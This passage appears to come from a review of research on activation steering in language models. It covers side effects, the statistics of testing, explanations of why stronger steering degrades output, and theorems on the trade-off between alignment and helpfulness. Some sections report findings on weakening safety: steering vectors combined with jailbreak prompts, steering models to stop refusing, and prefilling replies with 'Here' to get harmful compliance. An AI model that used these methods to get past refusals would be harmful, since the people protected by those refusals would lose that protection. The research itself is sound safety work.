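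The side effects were hard to guess from the target. Steering against one type of hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. In some settings, steering Qwen against implicit bias made its explicit bias worse. The side effects also depended on the method. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama to invent fewer facts, CAA made it contradict its source text more often, while a method that finds its direction by principal component analysis made it do so less often. Both methods had the same target, so steering Llama to invent fewer facts can't have required the harm that CAA caused.

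By default, Siu and colleagues rejected settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much, as measured by KL divergence. Without this check, steering against hallucination and for harmful compliance was at least as effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. But entanglement can rise without any loss of capability, because it counts improvements as well as harm, and some of the datasets, such as the one on political views, ask questions with no right answer. Random variation in test scores also makes entanglement positive even when steering has no side effects.

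An average can also be misleading about the target behaviour. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* tests steering meant to reduce social stereotypes, both in pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, and in fine-tuned ones. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to stereotypes. The aggregate scores did not show this difference.

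Suppose a model gives 30 stereotyped answers, 40 unstereotyped ones and 30 irrelevant ones. After steering, it gives 30, 60 and 10. The model gives as many stereotyped answers as before, even though the rise in unstereotyped answers from 40% to 60% looks like a large reduction in bias. The researchers use "intervention fidelity" to mean how far an intervention does what its designers intended. They hypothesise that fine-tuning squeezes activations into fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap more.

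### Why harmless traits can affect safety

Goyal and Daumé steered refusal itself, so some effect on safety is not surprising. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that CAA vectors for traits with no obvious link to refusal can also weaken safety. They tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and measured how often each gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. Steering alone typically changed that rate by less than 15 percentage points. Combined with simple, published jailbreak prompts, it raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made models less safe. Surprisingly, a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them safer.

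Li and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. Earlier research found a direction in activation space that largely controls refusal. A steering vector for another trait may point partly along this direction or partly against it, and cosine similarity measures how much:

cos(v, r) = (v · r) / (‖v‖ ‖r‖)

The cosine between the steering vector v and the refusal direction r is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Adding a steering vector of length 10 whose cosine with r is −0.2 lowers the activation's component along r by 2, whatever else the vector does.

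For each vector, the researchers measured how fast the rate of unsafe answers rose with steering strength and compared this with the cosine. The cosine accounted for 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors in the five larger models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B. The relationship was steeper in larger models. In Qwen2.5 32B, a cosine lower by 0.1 went with a rise of about 19 points in unsafe answers per unit of steering strength.

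These correlations are impressive, but they come from a handful of vectors per model and from the type of jailbreak that gave the clearest results. In a more direct test, removing the refusal component from the vectors typically reduced the changes in safety by only 15% to 25% in the larger models. Overlap with this one direction is therefore part of the cause, but probably not most of it. Refusal may depend on several directions, or later layers may restore the removed component.

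The same overlap affects ordinary users. In the Qwen models, a vector that pointed along the refusal direction sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, and one that pointed against it reduced them. If we tested only harmless requests, the second vector would look like an improvement.

### Predicting side effects in advance

Testing every vector on every behaviour takes a lot of compute, so a way to predict side effects with less would be useful. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) looked for one for SAE features. He steered with 300 features from each of four models, ranging in size from Pythia-70M to Llama 3.1 8B, and recorded how consistent each feature's effect was across texts and how many other features it disturbed in a later layer. He then tried to predict both from statistics that require no steering, such as how close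 a feature's direction is to those of other features, how often it is active alongside them, and how directly it affects the output scores.

The predictions were moderately good. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured numbers of disturbed features was 0.63 in Llama, 0.61 in Pythia, 0.56 in GPT-2-small and 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B. Duan also ranked features he hadn't used to fit the predictor and tested the best and worst of them on new texts. In Llama, the features predicted to be clean disturbed 26% fewer others, relative to the size of their effect on the output, than those predicted to be messy. The reduction was 13% in GPT-2 and 4% in Gemma, and there was no reliable difference in Pythia. The features predicted to be clean had more consistent effects in GPT-2 and Pythia, but not in Llama or Gemma.

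So the side effects of SAE steering are partly predictable, enough to help choose which features to test first. The predictions can't replace the tests, because the most useful statistic differed between models, each comparison group had only 25 to 32 features, and disturbing a feature doesn't necessarily make the model's answer wrong.

Results at one steering strength also may not carry over to another. In November 2026, Hewitt trained a single vector that steers for four different tasks at four different strengths (*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*). He also trained two vectors that each steer for their own task but steer for an unrelated third task when added together. He built these vectors to show they were possible, so ordinary CAA vectors may behave more regularly. Still, a safety check at a strength of 1 doesn't cover a strength of 2, and checking two vectors separately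 doesn't cover their sum.

### How many questions does it take?

On Llama 3.1 8B, two of the methods that Goyal and Daumé tested lowered MMLU accuracy by 7 and 8 points, but neither drop was statistically significant. Each evaluation used 500 questions. Tests of this size can rule out a severe loss of capability, but not a smaller one.

Suppose the true loss is one percentage point. The most efficient way to detect it is to give the steered and unsteered models the same questions and look only at those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Let c be the share of such questions and d the loss. The number of questions needed is roughly

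n ≈ 7.85 × c / d²

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the usual 5% significance level. If steering changes 5.5% of the answers from right to wrong and 4.5% from wrong to right, then c = 0.10 and d = 0.01, so the test needs about 7,850 questions. With only 500, the 95% confidence interval would extend 2.8 points either side of the measured change, so even a measured change of zero would be compatible with a true loss of more than two points.

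Gentle steering takes fewer questions to check. If it turns 1.5% of the answers from right to wrong and corrects 0.5%, the loss is still one point, but c, the share of answers that change either way, is only 0.02, and about 1,570 questions are enough. Testing the two models on different questions would take about 33,000 for each model at an accuracy of around 70%. Larger losses need far fewer questions because, for a given c, the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the loss. With c at 0.10, about 870 questions are enough to detect a loss of three points.

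If the model writes its answers by drawing tokens at random, two runs of the same unsteered model will disagree on some questions, which raises c and the number of questions needed. Testing many behaviours at once makes false alarms more likely. With 17 independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 58% chance that at least one shows a significant change when nothing has changed.

### What a claim of cost-free control must show

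Anyone who claims that a method controls a model at no cost should report:

- how much the behaviour changed, and the losses from a prompt or another method that changes it by the same amount, since a push too weak to do anything also costs nothing;
- the quality of answers that the model writes out in full, including whether they end;
- results on tasks that played no part in choosing the vector, the layer or the strength;
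- changes in other behaviours, including refusal of harmful requests under adversarial prompts;
- a confidence interval for each change, narrow enough to rule out any loss large enough to matter.

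## Why does a stronger push damage the output?

Researchers have proposed three main causes. A strong push can move an activation out of the region where activations normally lie. It can disturb other features that overlap with the target. It can also trigger responses in later layers that a weaker push doesn't. All three can happen at once, but some depend on how the push is made, so a different method might avoid them.

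### Leaving the activation manifold

On ordinary inputs, a model's activations occupy a region much smaller than the whole space available to them. Researchers call this region the activation manifold. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or its equivalent in more dimensions.) During training, later layers learn to process activations from this region, but nothing in training makes them produce sensible output from activations far outside it.

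Adding a vector moves an activation in a straight line, so where the manifold curves, a long enough push takes the activation off it. For example, in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. The activations for the seven answers lay in order around a loop. If the loop were a perfect circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday would pass about a fifth of the radius from the centre, where no day is much nearer than any other.

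Wurgaft and colleagues averaged the activations for each day and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with points on the curve between two days, or on the straight line between the same two days. Probability passed from each day to the next in order along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't adjacent along the line. They saw the same contrast for months, letters and ages. Near the middle of some straight lines, unrelated tokens became more likely than any single answer. The two routes start and end at the same activations, so the difference must come from the points between.

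Distances along the curve also predicted how much the model's output differed between two answers. For the concept of age, the correlation was 0.999 for distances along the curve, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances. But these concepts have simple shapes, and both ends of every route were averages of normal activations. Nobody has mapped a similar curve for sycophancy, and a strong CAA push usually ends outside the normal region instead of crossing a gap in it. The experiment shows that leaving the manifold can damage the output, but it doesn't show that this causes most of the damage in everyday steering.

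### Separating preference from utility

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to explain how behaviour and damage change across the full range of steering strengths. They measure preference and utility. Preference is the model's leaning towards the target behaviour, such as praising a restaurant in a review. Utility is its ability to write a readable review, positive or negative.

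For each question they take two matched answers, A⁺ with the behaviour and A⁻ with its opposite, and compute the probability P that the model gives to each:

preference log-odds = log [ P(A⁺) / P(A⁻) ]

utility log-odds = log [ (P(A⁺) + P(A⁻)) / (1 − P(A⁺) − P(A⁻)) ]

Suppose each answer starts with a probability of 0.02. Preference is then 0 and utility is −3.2. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.003 for the positive answer and 0.0001 for the negative one, preference rises to 3.4 and utility falls to −5.8. The positive answer is now 30 times as likely as the negative one, but both are less likely than before. The lost probability may have gone to nonsense or to other good reviews with different wording, and utility is the same in either case.

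Xu and colleagues applied these measures to Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, steering for psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench. They compared three kinds of control. One was a steering vector. Another was LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning that adds the product of two small matrices to a weight matrix. The third was local weight fine-tuning, which trains one part of the network directly. Each of these adds something to the activation, and a multiplier m scales what it adds:

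| Method | Change to the activation |
|---|---|
| Steering vector | m v |
| LoRA | m B A h |
| Local weight fine-tuning | m (ΔW h + Δb) |

B and A are LoRA's two small matrices, h is the input to the layer, and ΔW and Δb are the trained changes to the layer's weights and constant term.

All three methods produced curves of similar shape. The preference curve rose in proportion to m when m was small, then bent and finally levelled off. Utility peaked near m = 0, declined as m moved away in either direction, and eventually levelled off too.

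To explain these shapes, Xu and colleagues assume that later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it is from the manifold. They describe the decline with a validity-decay function:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

Here m₀ is the strength at which the line of steered activations meets the manifold, L sets how far the push can go before validity drops, and p sets how steeply it drops. With m₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, validity is 0.8 at m = 1, 0.5 at m = 2 and 0.1 at m = 6. Positive and negative pushes get separate values of m₀, L and p. The two measures then follow

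preference log-odds = (a m + c) D(m) + b

utility log-odds = c′ D(m) + b′

where a, b, c, b′ and c′ are constants fitted to the data. While D is close to 1, preference rises in a straight line with slope a. As D falls, it cancels more and more of the gain. The utility formula has no term like a m, because Xu and colleagues assume that the push has almost no component along the direction that carries utility. On this account, utility falls only because decoding fails.

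### What the fitted curves can prove

The formulas fit well, with R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, above 0.95 in most settings. But the preference formula has nine adjustable constants and the utility formula has eight, and formulas that flexible can match many smooth curves.

As a harder test, Xu and colleagues fitted the curves on training questions and applied them to test questions. For steering vectors, the utility curve had an R² of at least 0.96 there in 17 of 18 cases. The preference curve did less well. For local weight fine-tuning on AxBench, its R² ranged from −1.2 to −12.0, meaning that guessing the average would have been more accurate.

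Even a perfect fit wouldn't establish the cause, because the fitting doesn't measure how far an activation is from the manifold. The decay is inferred from the same probabilities it is supposed to explain. The levelling off may also have a simpler explanation. Transformers rescale activations, so when a push is much longer than the original activation, little remains except the steering vector, and pushing harder changes very little, whatever the manifold's shape.

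*Steering at the Source* (2026) gives some independent support for the manifold account. In its tests on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, coherence collapsed earlier and more steeply when steering amplified a trait than when it pushed the model towards neutral answers. The manifold account would predict this, since these models normally give neutral answers rather than adopt extreme personas.

Xu and colleagues also found that a slight push sometimes raised utility. If their measure is sound, this refutes the claim that every intervention lowers utility, and the unsteered activation isn't always in the best place.

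### Training for both at once: SPLIT

Xu and colleagues used this analysis to design a training objective called SPLIT, which applies to vectors, LoRA and local weights. Training minimises

λ₊ℓ₊ + λ₋ℓ₋ + γ max(0, θ − (ℓ₋ − ℓ₊))

where ℓ₊ = −log P(A⁺) and ℓ₋ = −log P(A⁻). The first two terms keep both answers likely, which protects utility. The last term penalises the model until its preference for A⁺, which equals ℓ₋ − ℓ₊, reaches the margin θ. The constants λ₊, λ₋ and γ set the balance.

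On AxBench, SPLIT got the highest score for expressing the concept in all six combinations of model and control method. On a combined score that also counts fluency and following instructions, it beat RePS, an earlier objective that also trains on preferences, in only four of the six. The largest gain was for LoRA on Qwen, from 1.40 to 1.64 out of 2. RePS was slightly ahead for LoRA and local weights on Gemma.

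The AxBench test had only 80 questions, so most of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The tests also covered only the steered behaviours and the quality of the steered answers, not arithmetic or general knowledge. SPLIT may improve the trade-off between producing a behaviour and writing fluently, but these results don't show that it preserves other abilities.

### Probability piling up on a few words

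A strong push can ruin text even if the activation never meets an unreliable layer. The simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues has no later layers at all, only a final step that turns an activation into word scores. Adding α times a difference-of-means vector changes the probability of a token z in proportion to

p(z) e^(αM(z))

where p(z) is its probability without steering. M(z) measures how much more likely the token is after the positive examples than after the negative ones, as an average difference in log-probability.

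Here is what the formula gives for a vocabulary of three words, with M set to 0 for "the", 2 for "good" and 3 for "wonderful":

| Strength α | "the" | "good" | "wonderful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 5 | under 0.01% | 6% | 94% |

As the push gets stronger, a token gains probability until the average M rises above its own M, and then loses probability. The average keeps rising because probability keeps moving to the tokens with the highest M. So "good" rises and then falls, and only "wonderful" never stops rising. Long before "wonderful" takes nearly all the probability, the model has almost stopped producing "the", which it needs to write a sentence. This may be one reason why strongly steered models repeat the same few words.

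Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that nearly every token follows this rise and fall, and that words outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than words inside it. Some strengths can therefore make the concept prominent while the vocabulary is still varied. The peaks depend on the context, so the best strength for one prompt may be too high for another. The researchers checked these predictions on eleven language models. The proof assumes that each concept is a separate set of words, which isn't true of a behaviour such as honesty.

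### Overlapping features

Steering can also damage the output because features share directions. A model needs to represent far more concepts than its activations have dimensions. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the superposition hypothesis as the idea that models fit these concepts in by using overlapping directions.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives a simple case: three independent concepts can't all be at right angles in two dimensions. Suppose the concepts are cheerfulness, French and arithmetic, and their directions are spaced evenly around a circle:

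- cheerfulness: (1, 0)
- French: (−0.5, 0.87)
- arithmetic: (−0.5, −0.87)

Later layers read each concept by multiplying the activation by the concept's direction, number by number, and adding the results. They ignore negative totals. When the model is writing French, the activation is (−0.5, 0.87), which gives 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts, so the overlap does no harm. The model can store three concepts in two dimensions as long as it rarely needs two of them at once.

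If we now add twice the cheerfulness direction, the activation becomes (1.5, 0.87). The cheerfulness reading is 1.5 and the French reading is 0, so the model has become cheerful but stopped writing French. Subtracting a direction can also switch on unrelated features. If no concept is active and we subtract the cheerfulness direction once, the French and arithmetic readings both rise to 0.5.

The three directions add up to zero, so the three readings always do too. Raising one reading by 1 therefore lowers the other two by 1 in total, whichever vector in the plane we add. Measurement error doesn't cause this side effect, because the vector here matches the cheerfulness direction exactly.

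When the model is using French and not arithmetic, we can instead add (1, 0.58), which raises cheerfulness by 1, leaves French unchanged and lowers only arithmetic. If the model is doing arithmetic and not French, adding (1, −0.58) lowers only French. A fixed vector has to damage one of the two, but a push that depends on the input can lower whichever one the model isn't using.

Real models have many more dimensions, so random directions overlap less. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64. A push of length 10 would change the reading of an unrelated feature by about 0.16, and a push of length 64 would change it by about 1. If small readings don't affect later layers, a weak push could do almost no harm while a somewhat stronger one could disturb thousands of features. That would fit the sudden loss of mathematical ability in Llama 3.1 8B when O'Brien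 and colleagues raised their clamp, though nobody has shown that this was the cause.

A steering vector can pick up stray features from its examples, a problem that *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also describes. Increasing the steering strength amplifies these features along with the wanted part.

It is uncertain how much overlap matters in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a single neuron contributes to two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Such collisions therefore seem rare when a model runs normally. But a steering vector can be active even when it is irrelevant to the text, so it may cause collisions that would not usually occur.

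Steering vectors may not be made of the features researchers think they are. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used a sparse autoencoder to break down steering vectors for 950 concepts. The feature for the intended concept appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. Either the vectors work through something other than the matching feature, or the autoencoder's features aren't the units the model uses.

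### Different effects at different strengths

Increasing the steering strength doesn't always produce more of the same behaviour and more interference, though both the manifold account and the overlap account allow for that. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers for a different task at each of four strengths, one of which makes the model write with negative sentiment.

He found the vector by gradient descent, adjusting it until the model gave the desired answers at each strength, with a penalty on KL divergence to limit other changes. A network can respond in this way because its layers are non-linear. Many contain units that output max(0, x), which is zero until the input passes a threshold. Three such units can combine into

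max(0, α − 1) − 2 max(0, α − 2) + max(0, α − 3)

which is zero up to α = 1, rises to 1 at α = 2, and is zero again from α = 3 upwards. If this quantity controlled a behaviour, the behaviour would appear at medium strength and vanish at high strength. With enough units, a network could respond differently in many ranges.

One objection is that Hewitt searched for strange vectors, and an average of real activations might behave more simply. Hewitt replies that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd too, and that nobody has defined a "natural" vector in a way that rules out his examples. He also accepts that some directions may be linear. For vectors trained or averaged in the usual way, Xu and colleagues' curves suggest a fairly regular response when the steering strength is near zero and problems at larger strengths.

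### Steered activations that match no prompt

A stronger push may damage the output because steering puts the model into states that no text could produce, and the model works less well there. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves the first part of this explanation. It shows that if training starts from randomly drawn weights, then with probability 1 no prompt produces the same activation as a steered one.

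The proof starts from the fact that prompts are finite strings of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so they can be listed one by one. The activations they produce are a list of points in a continuous space. For any two prompts s and s′, define

g(Θ) = ‖ h(s′) − (h(s) + v) ‖²

Θ stands for the model's weights, and h(s) and h(s′) are the activations for the two prompts, with any earlier steering included in h(s). All three terms on the right depend on Θ. g is zero exactly when the steered activation for s matches the natural activation for s′.

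If the network uses smooth functions such as GELU, g is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its own Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a line has no area. Mishra and colleagues construct one set of weights for which g is above zero, so g isn't zero everywhere. Randomly drawn weights therefore give a match with probability 0. Adding this probability over every pair of prompts still gives 0, because the pairs can also be listed one by one. An earlier result shows that a finite number of training steps doesn't undo this kind of property.

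The theorem covers difference-of-means vectors such as CAA's. Someone could build a vector that forces a match at one token, but Mishra and colleagues prove that the activations almost surely diverge at the next token.

The researchers also tried to find prompts that would produce the same activations as steering in three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, which they steered either to stop refusing or to act evil. They used SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When the researchers instead picked the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, and running it gave unsteered answers.

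In another test, the prompt included up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the actual request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama 3.2 1B often complied, as it does under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered activations as the number of examples grew. A prompt and a steering vector can therefore produce similar behaviour through different internal states.

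### Unreachable does not mean worse

None of this shows that steering must reduce capability. The theorem applies equally to a push of one billionth of the activation's length, which would leave practically every answer the same. It doesn't establish how far a steered activation is from the nearest one that a prompt can produce, and Mishra and colleagues leave that as an open question. The manifold account is about distance, and an activation that matches no prompt exactly can still lie well inside the region that later layers handle reliably.

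The theorem also doesn't apply to the text a model writes, since different activations can lead to the same words. For example, when Mishra and colleagues forced Llama 3 8B to begin its reply with "Here", the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 4% to 93%, close to the 99% they got by steering.

Some activations that no prompt can produce are better than the originals. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, November 2026) analysed a weight edit that the OpenAI model GPT-6 Astra had made to Qwen3.5-0.8B. The edit greatly improved the small model's mathematics, mainly by stopping it from getting stuck in loops. The paper showed that the edit amounts to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activation. The theorem doesn't cover pushes of varying strength, but there is no reason to expect the edited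 activations to match those from any prompt either. The same is true of fine-tuning, which changes activations throughout a model and often makes it more capable.

### Which causes depend on the method?

Leaving a curved manifold is mainly a problem for straight pushes. Methods that follow the curve avoid it where the curve is known, and a later section covers tests of these methods. Prompting also avoids it, because the model computes every activation from text as usual, though an odd enough prompt can still produce a poor answer. The change in length is likewise specific to addition. Adding a vector of equal length at right angles to an activation turns the activation by 45 degrees and lengthens it by 41%. For this reason, *A geometric account of activation steering through angle* proposes setting the angle and length separately.

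Xu and colleagues trained each update, whether a vector, a LoRA or local weights, and then multiplied it by m, so all three methods moved the activation further along a straight line at the layer where the update acts. A new LoRA trained to show more of the behaviour would not have to follow that line. The similar curves for the three methods are therefore good evidence about scaling up a finished intervention, but weak evidence that fine-tuning in general meets the same limit.

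Strength settings can also mislead when methods apply the push differently. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared uniform steering of Qwen3.6-27B with two more targeted methods. Under uniform steering, cross-entropy (a measure of how unlikely the text is) rose and coherence fell at high strengths. When the targeted methods steered for compassion, cross-entropy fell as the strength rose.

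Overlap between features is harder to avoid, because every method has a limited number of dimensions to work with. But as the French example shows, a push that depends on the input can move the interference onto features that aren't in use, and fine-tuning can rearrange the features. Overlap makes a loss unavoidable for every method only if the model needs more features at once than it has room to keep apart. No experiment described here shows that steering for ordinary behaviours reaches that point.

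Any steering method can concentrate probability on certain words, since prompting and fine-tuning also make some words more likely than others. This damages the output when the method favours the same words regardless of what kind of word should come next. To write cheerfully, a model has to prefer "wonderful" to "awful" where an adjective belongs, but it doesn't need to change the probability of "the" elsewhere.

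## Do any theorems prove that loss grows with steering strength?

Two sets of theorems prove that loss grows with steering strength, each under strong assumptions. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower limit on how far steering shifts a behaviour and an upper limit on how often the steered model answers unrelated questions correctly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues work out exactly what steering does to a simplified model. In both cases, weak steering changes the behaviour in proportion to its strength, while the loss grows with the square of the strength.

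### A lower limit on behaviour

Wolf and colleagues score an answer +1 if it shows the wanted behaviour and −1 if it doesn't. The behaviour expectation B is the average score, so a model that refuses a harmful request a quarter of the time has B = 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. They measure helpfulness as the probability P of the correct answer to an unrelated question. Their main theorems cover single-token answers.

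Steering adds vectors at several layers, and the later layers transform them. Their effect on the output depends on the total change in the last activation, which the model converts into word scores. Wolf and colleagues assume that this change has length λα, where α is the steering strength and λ depends on the model. They also assume that each unit of length raises the score of every wanted answer by at least Δ relative to every unwanted one.

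Since the model turns scores into probabilities by exponentials, the push multiplies the odds of a wanted answer by at least e^(Δλα). That gives

B ≥ tanh(½Δλα + arctanh B₀)

where B₀ is the value without steering and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The theorem as published leaves out the ½, though the paper's own proof ends with it. A quick check shows that the ½ belongs there. With B₀ = −0.5 the odds are 1 to 3, and with Δλα = 1 they become 2.72 to 3, so B is −0.05. The published formula gives 0.42. The slip doubles the apparent effect of a given strength but leaves the shape of the curve alone.

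Near α = 0 the curve is almost straight, with slope ½Δλ(1 − B₀²). This slope is close to zero when B₀ is close to −1, so a model that almost never shows the behaviour needs fairly strong steering before the behaviour changes noticeably.

### An upper limit on correct answers

For questions unrelated to the behaviour, Wolf and colleagues assume that the push shifts the scores of the T likeliest answers at random. Per unit of length, the shifts have variance σ², which must be above zero. If those T answers hold a share 1 − ε of the probability, then with probability 1 − 2/T

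P ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) k (1 − ε)(1 + ½(λσβ)²α²)]

P₀ is the probability of the correct answer without steering. The random shifts raise some wrong answers relative to the correct one and lower others, and k is the smaller group's share of the wrong answers' probability. β is an average size for the shifts, in units of σ, so λσβ measures how quickly the disturbance grows with strength. (The paper writes α for k and r_e for steering strength.)

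Here are both limits for B₀ = −0.5, Δλ = 1, P₀ = 0.8, k = 1, ε = 0 and λσβ = 1:

| Strength | B at least (as published) | B at least (with the ½) | P at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.42 | −0.46 | 0.799 |
| 1 | 0.42 | −0.05 | 0.727 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.74 | 0.421 |

At a strength of 0.1, the behaviour has moved by at least 0.04 and the upper limit on correct answers has fallen by less than 0.001. At a strength of 3, the behaviour has mostly switched, and the model answers correctly at most 42% of the time.

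### Why random noise gives a quadratic loss

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.80. Noise that raises the correct answer's score by 1 relative to the wrong answer's lifts the probability to 0.92, and noise that lowers it by 1 cuts the probability to 0.60. If both are equally likely, the average is 0.756, a loss of 4.4 points. With noise half as large, the probabilities are 0.87 and 0.71, and the average loss is 1.2 points, about a quarter as much. The parts of the change that are proportional to the noise cancel in the average. A loss remains because the curve relating score to probability bends, so a model that already favors the correct answer gains less probability from a higher score than it loses from an equally lower one.

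By the same arithmetic, noise helps the model where it is wrong. If the correct answer starts at 0.20, the larger noise raises its average probability to 0.244. Noise pulls a model towards guessing, which hurts a capable model overall because it is right more often than chance. Similarly, Wolf and colleagues prove that under very strong steering, average helpfulness tends to at most 1/N on questions with N possible answers, or 25% on a four-option test.

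### How much loss does the theorem force?

The theorem proves less than the table suggests. The table uses k = 1 so that the limit starts exactly at P₀, but k is the smaller of two shares and can't exceed ½. With k = ½ and everything else unchanged, the limit on correct answers is 0.889 without steering, 0.842 at a strength of 1 and 0.593 at a strength of 3. The model started at 0.80, so at a strength of 1 it could lose nothing, or even improve, without contradicting the theorem. With k = ½ and ε = 0, the limit drops below P₀ only once λσβα exceeds √2, whatever P₀ is. A smaller k raises this threshold.

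The guarantee also covers only some questions. The proof assumes that steering raises at least one wrong answer relative to the correct one and lowers at least one other. This assumption fails when the correct answer receives the largest or smallest shift, which has a probability of 2/T, where T is the number of likely answers. The guarantee therefore holds 80% of the time with ten likely answers and half the time with four. When the correct answer receives the largest shift, steering makes the model more likely to answer correctly.

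For an answer of N tokens, the guarantee weakens to a probability of at least 1 − 2N/T. With T = 10, that lower bound falls to zero at five tokens, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the whole answer. Wolf and colleagues mention a looser alternative, which applies the one-token limit to a single token of the answer.

The most important assumption is σ² > 0, which in effect means that steering disturbs unrelated answers. The theorem derives the loss in capability from that disturbance. Methods such as null-space steering try to make the disturbance zero on unrelated inputs. If they succeed, the α² term disappears and the limit stays at or above P₀ at any steering strength.

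### What Wolf and colleagues measured

To test the theorems, Wolf and colleagues steered two versions of Llama 2 13B. They pushed the pretrained version towards harmless and non-racist answers, and the chat version, which already had safety training, towards harmful and racist ones. They computed each steering vector from 128 pairs of contrasting texts, using principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences between the pairs vary most. They measured behaviour on 100 harmful instructions or 100 racist statements, and helpfulness on 100 questions from each of three MMLU subjects: international law, medical genetics and high-school computer science.

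B followed an S-shaped curve in all four cases, and a strength of 2.5 turned it from negative to positive. The probability of the correct MMLU answer peaked near zero strength and fell on both sides, though Wolf and colleagues judged the loss at 2.5 fairly small. The chat model's scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, had the same peaked shape. The team also ran the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

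They also checked the assumptions directly. They looked at the ten most likely tokens, which usually hold over 90% of the probability. Steering changed these tokens' scores relative to the correct answer by amounts that roughly followed a bell curve, and the spread of the curve grew in proportion to steering strength. The spread per unit of strength, λσ, was about 0.5 in the chat model. In the pretrained model, it was 0.2 for the fairness vector and 0.1 for the harmlessness vector. A fivefold range across so few cases suggests that the size of these changes depends heavily on the model and the vector.

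The constants agree only loosely with the theory. Fitting the helpfulness curve gave λσβ between 0.33 and 0.66, while the measured noise gave 0.1 to 0.4. Fitting the published behaviour formula gave Δλ between 0.5 and 3, while the measured separation of answers gave 0.1 to 0.4. Restoring the ½ to that formula doubles the fitted values, to between 1 and 6, and widens the gap. Wolf and colleagues attribute the gap to measuring the separation over the whole range of steering strengths, when most of the behavioural change happens in a narrow part of it.

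With the fitted values of λσβ, the theorem doesn't guarantee any loss until the strength reaches somewhere between 2.1 and 4.3, and the behaviour had already switched by 2.5. The experiments are therefore better evidence of loss than the theorem. But the parabolic shape is weak evidence for the noise explanation, because almost any smooth curve looks like a parabola close to its peak. The peak's position near zero is stronger evidence, but a peak slightly to one side would be hard to detect with 100 questions per subject.

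### Linear gain and quadratic loss

If the gain is proportional to strength and the loss to its square, halving the strength halves the gain but cuts the loss to a quarter. Weaker steering then causes less loss for each unit of gain, which is why Wolf and colleagues recommend it.

The argument doesn't depend on their noise model. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares two steering vectors u and v and proves that the KL divergence between the resulting output distributions is

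½ (u − v)ᵀ F (u − v)

plus terms that shrink faster as u approaches v. F is the Fisher information, a matrix that gives the KL divergence caused by a small push in each direction. Setting v to zero gives the divergence from the unsteered model, which therefore grows with the square of a small push.

*CANS* (2026), a method that steers by adjusting neurons, turns this kind of cost into a limit on control. Let g record how much the behaviour improves per unit of change in each neuron, and suppose that a change x costs ½xᵀFx in capability. With a capability budget b, the largest possible gain, to first order, is

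√(2b · gᵀF⁻¹g)

The capability loss grows with the square of the change in behaviour. If a 10-point change in behaviour lowers capability by one point, a 20-point change lowers it by four points and a 40-point change by sixteen.

O'Brien and colleagues' clamping results for Llama 3.1 8B roughly follow this rule at first. Raising the clamp from 1.0 to 2.0 multiplied the gain in refusal by 2.2 and the loss on MMLU by 3.8, where the rule predicts 4.7. Raising it from 2.0 to 4.0 multiplied the gain by only 1.5 and the loss by 6, where the rule predicts 2.2. The rule describes small pushes, and losses from larger ones can far exceed its predictions.

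The same model's GSM8K score rose by five points at the lowest clamp before collapsing. That could be chance, but if the gain is real, a quadratic loss can't account for it. The *CANS* limit assumes that capability falls in every direction away from the original model, as if the original were better than every nearby model. KL divergence from the original rises in every direction, but a model can diverge from the original and still improve. To prove that steering must reduce capability, one has to show why a small push can't improve the model, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues try to do this.

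### A model simple enough to solve

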